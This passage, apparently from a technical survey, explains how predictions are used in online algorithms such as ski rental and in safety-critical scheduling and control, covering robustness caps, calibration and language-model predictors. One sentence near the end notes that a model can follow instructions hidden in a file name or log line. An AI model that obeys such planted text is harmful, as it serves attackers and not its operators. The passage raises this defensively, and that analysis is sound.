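Let δ be the largest allowed chance that the truth lies outside the interval. The distributionally robust competitive ratio is the highest expected ratio over all distributions that respect this limit. The worst such distribution puts probability 1 − δ on the hardest case inside the interval and δ on the hardest case overall. The result is therefore

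(1 − δ) · c + δ · r,

where c is the worst ratio inside the interval and r is the cap.

A skier can now calculate λ instead of guessing it. If the whole interval lies at or above the price of the skis, the hedging rule has c = 1 + λ and r = 1 + 1/λ. For δ up to 1/2, the best choice is λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)), which gives a ratio of 1 + 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With 90 percent coverage, δ is 0.1, so λ is 1/3 and the ratio is 1.6. For forecasts of a short season, Sun and colleagues' refined rule buys on day b and has a lower ratio of 1 + δ, or 1.1.

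Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, prove that the best achievable ratio is always a concave function of δ, so it rises fastest when the predictor is nearly perfect. In the skier's formula, a drop in coverage from 100 to 99 percent raises the ratio by about 0.2, as much as a drop from 90 to 80 percent. They also show how to compute the critical accuracy below which a prediction brings no improvement, which is 50 percent for the hedging rule.

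Yoshinaga and Kawase extend their analysis to nested intervals. Suppose a predictor gives a narrow interval with 50 percent coverage and a wider one with 80 percent. The ratio is 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.2r, where c₁ and c₂ are the worst ratios inside the two intervals. With only one interval, a prediction that just misses counts as a complete failure. More intervals distinguish near misses from large errors, much as an error curve does. Yoshinaga and Kawase are unsure, however, whether real predictors can supply reliable nested intervals.

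### When the stated confidence is wrong

If the predictor overstates its coverage, the skier chooses too small a λ. The formula still applies with the true δ in place of the stated one. The table shows the highest expected ratio after a forecast of a long season; the deterministic baseline is 2.

| Stated coverage | Cap | True coverage as stated | True coverage 90% | True coverage 75% | True coverage 50% |
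|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.9 | 1.20 | 2.09 | 3.56 | 6.03 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 1.87 | 1.69 | 1.87 | 2.15 |

If a skier trusts a claimed coverage of 99 percent, the guarantee is worse than the baseline once the true coverage drops below about 91 percent. For a claim of 90 percent, the threshold is 75 percent. If the claimed coverage is 100 percent, λ is zero and there is no cap. The claimed coverage is most likely to be wrong after the workload changes, because past and future cases are then no longer exchangeable.

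*Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) includes this kind of error in the guarantee itself. Its predictor gives the probability that the season will last longer than b days. Such a predictor is calibrated if, among all the seasons to which it gives a 70 percent chance, 70 percent do last that long. Let α be the largest calibration error, m the mean squared error and p the average predicted probability. The skier's expected ratio is then at most

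1 + 2α + min{p + α, 2√(m + 3α)}.

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.01, the bound is 1.2 for a perfectly calibrated predictor but 1.9 if α is 0.05. A calibration error of five percentage points removes most of the guaranteed benefit. The algorithm also needs to be given a limit on α in advance, so the operator still has to trust a limit estimated from earlier data.

An operator who makes many similar decisions can learn how far to trust the stated confidence. Sun and colleagues' method groups similar predictions and updates the rule for a group after each decision in it. For ski rental, its average excess over the best policy's guaranteed ratio roughly halves each time the number of seasons grows eightfold. In simulations, the rule that took the stated confidence at face value did better at first, but the learning method later overtook it. The method assumes that similar predictions lead to similar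 costs, and it requires repeated decisions whose outcomes the operator can observe.

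## Which guarantee a safety-relevant deployment should require

An operator whose system can do harm should decide which outcomes are unacceptable, require a cap that rules them out, and only then look for the lowest error curve within the cap. *The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) recommends this order to engineers. Theorists usually trade robustness against consistency, but this paper treats robustness as a constraint and optimizes the rest. The advice has exceptions, and some kinds of harm fall outside both guarantees.

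### When an error curve becomes a promise

An error curve limits the cost only if the prediction error in use is also limited. Suppose that η is at most 0.1 · OPT in 99 percent of ski seasons. Kumar and colleagues' bounds then limit the obedient skier's ratio in those seasons to 1.1, and the hedging skier's, with λ = 1/2, to 1.7. In the other 1 percent, the hedging skier's ratio is at most 3, so the average over all seasons is at most about 1.71. The obedient skier's ratio has no bound in those seasons, so its average has no bound either.

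The obedient rule may still be better. Its average stays below 1.71 as long as its ratio in the bad seasons averages less than about 62. If skis cost 100, a ratio of 62 could come from renting for 6,200 days after a forecast of a short season.

The operator therefore has to ask whether such cases can occur in practice. If every season lasts between 20 and 365 days, the obedient skier at worst pays 100 when renting would have cost 20, or 365 when buying would have cost 100. The ratio therefore never exceeds 5, and the bound on the average falls to 1.14. A λ-rule with the same cap of 5 has a consistency of 1.25, compared with 1 for the obedient skier, so a cap that also covers impossible seasons would only add to the cost here.

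A physical limit can replace a proved cap if it is equally dependable. The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence because it comes from past data.

### Working back from the tolerable loss

An operator can derive λ from the largest acceptable ratio instead of from confidence in the predictor. If the ratio may never exceed 2.5, λ must be at least 2/3, because the λ-rule's cap is 1 + 1/λ. At λ = 2/3, the consistency is about 1.67 and Kumar and colleagues' error curve is 1.67 + 3η/OPT. This is below 2, the baseline's ratio, only when the error is less than about 0.11 · OPT. Benomar and Perchet's tighter analysis raises that limit to 0.2 · OPT. If errors of 0.3 · OPT are common, the tighter curve gives 2.17, so the skier has a better guarantee without the forecast.

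A skier who randomizes has even less to gain from a forecast. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2023) calculates the lowest expected ratio for a skier who has no forecast and whose ratio must not exceed a given limit in any season. The table compares this expected ratio with the λ-rule for expensive skis.

| Ratio may never exceed | λ | λ-rule's consistency | λ-rule's bound is below 2 while η/OPT is below | Best expected ratio without a forecast |
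|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.04 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.59 |

With a limit of 2.5, a perfect forecast of a long season improves the ratio only from 1.75 to 1.67. Combining the forecast with randomization doesn't help in long seasons because, when skis cost 100, buying before about day 66 risks exceeding the limit. The forecast helps more in seasons of medium length. A skier who correctly expects 90 days never buys and pays the optimum, while the randomizing skier still has an expected ratio of 1.75.

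Ignoring the prediction is therefore the better choice when the tolerable ratio is close to the baseline, or when errors often exceed the limit in the table. The predictor's own cost can also be a reason to ignore it, and Zhao and colleagues point out that competitive ratios normally leave this cost out. If a forecast costs 5 and the optimum is 100, the forecast adds 0.05 to the ratio, which cancels more than half of the improvement from 1.75 to 1.67.

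Agrawal and colleagues find an exact threshold in another problem. A vehicle has a fast image classifier that sometimes returns "I don't know" and a slow one that always returns a class. The system can try the fast one first or go straight to the slow one, and the prediction is the probability that the fast one will return a class. Let C and D be the running times of the fast and slow classifiers. The ratio of expected times is 1 + C/D if the system tries the fast classifier and it never returns a class, and D/C if the system skips the fast classifier when it would always have returned one.

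The prediction can affect the choice only if the operator tolerates both ratios. When C is half of D, the ratios are 1.5 and 2, so a limit of 1.8 forces the system to try the fast classifier first, whatever the prediction. The larger ratio is never below the golden ratio, about 1.618, so a prediction can't help an operator whose limit is at or below that. The ratios measure only time, so if the fast classifier confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign, the analysis counts that as a quick success.

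### What the cap should measure

A cap can be correct and still too loose to prevent harm. Rutten and colleagues give a rule for a controller that moves along a line and has convex costs. The rule keeps total cost within 1 + δ times the ideal schedule's cost when predictions are perfect, and within 1 + 3/δ + 2/δ² times that cost however wrong they are. For δ = 0.1, this cap is 231. If the ideal schedule for a small power network costs $1,000 a day, the rule guarantees only that the daily cost won't exceed $231,000, which is too high to protect most users. Setting δ = 1 lowers the cap to 6 but raises the ratio with perfect predictions to 2. Rutten and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a cap below 5 for δ = 0.1, so the best possible cap lies between 5 and 231.

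Even a tight ratio measures harm only indirectly, because the harm also depends on the size of the optimum. A ratio of 50 hardly matters if the best possible delay is a millisecond, but a ratio of 1.5 could be fatal if it means an ambulance takes 30 minutes instead of 20.

Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and the skier can't afford to spend more than 250 in a season. The optimum is never more than 100, so capping the competitive ratio at 2.5 keeps the skier within budget, but it makes every correctly predicted long season about two thirds more expensive than necessary. The skier could instead buy on day 1 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 150 if it is for a short one. This rule never costs more than 249, and it achieves the optimum whenever the forecast is right. Its competitive ratio is 100, because the skier might buy on day 1 and the season might end that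 day, but the loss is then only 99 and the skier is still within budget.

Another objection is that frequent small errors may do more total harm than rare large ones. In the example with 99 percent accuracy, the hedging skier's average bound is 1.71 times the optimum. Ordinary seasons contribute 0.69 of the 0.71 excess, and bad seasons contribute 0.02. Tightening the cap from 3 to 2.5 would reduce the bad seasons' contribution by 0.005 but raise the overall bound to 1.97.

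The objection is sound when losses add up and no single loss is ruinous. With λ = 1/2, the hedging skier pays 49 more than the obedient skier in every correctly predicted long season, but saves 9,701 when the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 10,000. If the other seasons are all long and correctly predicted, hedging lowers the total cost only if this happens at least once in about 200 seasons.

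A cap is for losses that an operator can't make up later, such as a death or a bankruptcy. It needn't be expensive, since the rule with purchases on days 1 and 150 prevents the same disaster and costs nothing extra when forecasts are right. The everyday cost in this example is high because the cap applies to the ratio, when the real concern is the total bill.

### Limits that must hold at every step

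A bound on total cost can hold even when a tank overflows or a computer misses a deadline. *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) therefore treats performance as the objective and safety as a separate hard constraint.

The 2023 paper by Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues works through a scheduling example. A processor has 10 seconds to finish a job that needs at most 8 units of work, and its power use is the square of its speed. Without a prediction, it runs at a steady speed of 0.8. With a prediction of 5 units, a speed of 0.5 would save the most energy if the prediction were right, but the job would miss its deadline if it needed more than 5 units.

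The algorithm instead sets an earlier, virtual deadline for the predicted 5 units. If the job is still running then, the processor speeds up enough to finish all 8 units by the real deadline. The operator allows at most 1.1 times the energy of the steady schedule, and the latest virtual deadline that stays within this limit is 7.6 seconds. The processor runs at a speed of about 0.66 until then and 1.25 afterwards. Compared with the steady schedule, this saves about 18 percent of the energy if the job needs 5 units or fewer, and uses more energy only if the job needs more than about 6.6 units.

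The job meets its deadline however wrong the prediction is, provided that 8 units is the true maximum and the processor can reach a speed of 1.25. If the processor's top speed were 1, the virtual deadline would have to move to 7 seconds, and the saving would shrink to about 11 percent.

The energy limit of 1.1 is relative to the steady schedule. No algorithm for this problem has a finite competitive ratio, because a scheduler that knew a job was tiny could run it very slowly and use almost no energy. An operator who required a finite competitive ratio would therefore have to reject every algorithm.

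Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, makes a similar separation for controllers that use predictions to plan several steps ahead. The competitive ratio covers only the cost, and safety depends on a separate assumption with two conditions. In every safe state, the controller must have an action that keeps the system safe for every disturbance in a known range. Any action that is safe for one disturbance in the range must also be safe for all the others. A designer can meet this second condition by building in fixed margins.

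For example, a tank holds 100 litres, up to 10 litres flow in at each step, and a pump can remove up to 10. The designer requires the pump to remove at least the amount above 90 litres. At a level of 96, the controller must pump out at least 6 litres, even if the predictor expects no inflow. The prediction can affect how much more it pumps, and therefore the cost, but it can't cause an overflow. If a storm delivers 15 litres in one step, the 10-litre assumption fails, and the competitive ratio doesn't prevent an overflow.

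Li's controller also adjusts its trust in the predictor as errors become known, but it can evaluate each plan only after the planned steps have passed. That delay can raise costs but doesn't endanger the tank, because the pumping rule doesn't depend on trust.

Research on power systems shows why penalties for unsafe behaviour aren't enough. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) studies controllers that keep a grid's frequency close to its target. A controller that learned to avoid penalties was safe in training but broke its safety limits in a test. Another controller, restricted to provably safe actions, stayed within those limits under the same conditions. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) applies a similar restriction to accumulated cost. At every round, this cost must stay within a limit set by a trusted policy,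 whereas earlier methods limited only the average.

*Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) uses machine learning both to forecast the inputs to a grid's planning problem and to approximate some of its constraints. The learned constraints need more caution, because if a learned stability limit is wrong, the planner can respect it and still choose an unstable setting.

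### When the bound is an average

Many caps, including the best ones for caching, apply to an expected ratio, which does little to protect someone who makes one large decision. Dinitz and colleagues calculate that if the season ends halfway to the break-even day, a skier with the best randomized plan has a 37 percent chance of a ratio above 2, while the deterministic plan never exceeds 2. The skier can't run the randomized algorithm many times and keep the best answer, as one could in an offline problem.

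An operator can limit this risk directly. A skier who tosses a fair coin to choose between the randomized and deterministic plans halves the chance of a ratio above 2, to 19 percent, and has an expected ratio of 1.79. Dinitz and colleagues show that better plans exist but are surprisingly complicated. The probability of buying drops to zero and rises again several times, and the number of these gaps can change when the permitted risk falls from 19 to 18 percent. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) instead evaluates an algorithm by its conditional value-at-risk.

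### Several components together

A system built from components with good guarantees can have a poor guarantee overall. Each component's ratio compares its cost with the best possible cost for the input it received, and an earlier component may already have made that input worse. Zhao and colleagues derive some simple conditions under which guarantees combine.

The easiest case is a system whose cost is the sum of its components' costs. Suppose two components have caps of 3 and 5. If the best possible cost for the whole system is at least 80 percent of the sum of the components' separate optimal costs, the system has a cap of 5/0.8, or 6.25. The two caps don't imply the 80 percent figure, so the operator has to prove it for the particular system.

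In a chain, each component's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose a database planner chooses how to answer a query and a scheduler then runs the plan. If the plan requires 20 times as much work as the best one, the scheduler can stay within its cap of 2, measured against the best schedule for that plan, and the user can still wait 40 times as long as necessary. The system's cap is the last component's cap multiplied, for each earlier stage, by the largest factor by which that stage can raise the next stage's optimum. Those factors don't follow from the earlier components' ratios, so even a perfectly consistent planner doesn't guarantee a consistent system.

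An error curve for a chain also requires a limit on how much each step can amplify an error. Suppose the first component's output is off by at most 0.01, and the next step magnifies this error at most tenfold and adds at most 0.02. The error in the last component's input is then at most 0.12. If that component has the error curve 1.5 + 2η, its ratio is at most 1.74. This method gives no bound if a tiny change in a step's input can abruptly change its output.

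Randomized components also need a check on whether another component can react to their random choices. If it can, a bound on the expected cost may fail unless the proof allows for such reactions.

Operators often add monitors, circuit breakers and fallback modes, but Zhao and colleagues warn that these don't have a competitive ratio just because they track costs or run a baseline. Their examples include Autopilot, which adjusts computing resources to the workload. Its limits and gradual changes are useful safeguards, but nobody has proved a competitive ratio for them. A fallback also works only if the system has spare capacity and can still reverse its action. Zhao and colleagues recommend that operators report how often a safeguard intervenes, which violations still occur, and the monitoring overhead.

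### Predictions written by a language model

A language model may give its prediction as free-form text, which has no standard error measure. Zhao and colleagues explain that an adapter must first convert the text into an object the theorem applies to, such as a number or a ranking. A cap that holds for every prediction still holds after this conversion, as long as the adapter always produces a valid object. If a model writes "probably a long winter" and the adapter turns this into 300 days, the hedging skier's ratio is still at most 3, even if the sentence was nonsense.

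The error curve also still holds, but the operator needs evidence about the errors, which can quickly become outdated because a new prompt, sampling method or model version can change them. A model's word probabilities don't reliably show whether its answer is right, and agreement among repeated answers shows only that the model is consistent. Conformal prediction can turn the answers into intervals, but coverage alone doesn't bound the algorithm's cost.

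Attackers can also manipulate the model through text, because a file name or log line can contain instructions that it follows. These uncertainties strengthen the case for a cap that makes no assumptions about the predictor.

Zhao and colleagues found no unconditional proof that any particular language model satisfies the assumptions of such a theorem. The closest case is a set of theorems about data streams, which assume that a predictor can identify the most frequent items. The accompanying experiments used ChatGPT and Gemini as predictors, but good results on the tested streams don't prove that the assumption holds on others.

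Research on control systems has similar gaps. In *InstructMPC*, Wu, Ai and Li (2025) use a language model to turn human instructions into disturbance forecasts for a conventional controller. For linear systems, they prove that the regret over T steps is at most of order √(T log T), so the average regret per step shrinks over time. This bounds performance over the whole run but doesn't by itself guarantee that the system stays within its limits at any given step.

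*Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) studies a language model that sets the weights in a controller's cost function. Some of the model's responses are invalid, while others are valid but make the controller perform badly. The paper calls both "control-relevant hallucinations". A format check can catch an invalid response, but finding a valid one that leads to bad performance requires running the controller, which is resource-intensive. The paper therefore trains a predictor of the controller's performance, which can also be wrong.

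In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), a language model produced sensible control actions from prompts alone, but the paper leaves hard safety checks on the model's output to future work. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) argues that when physical damage is irreversible, bounding the model's error matters more than improving its average behaviour. It finds the strongest guarantees in systems where the model only sets goals and a conventional controller chooses the actions. For systems where the model controls the machine directly, the survey lists only demonstrations and no formal guarantees.
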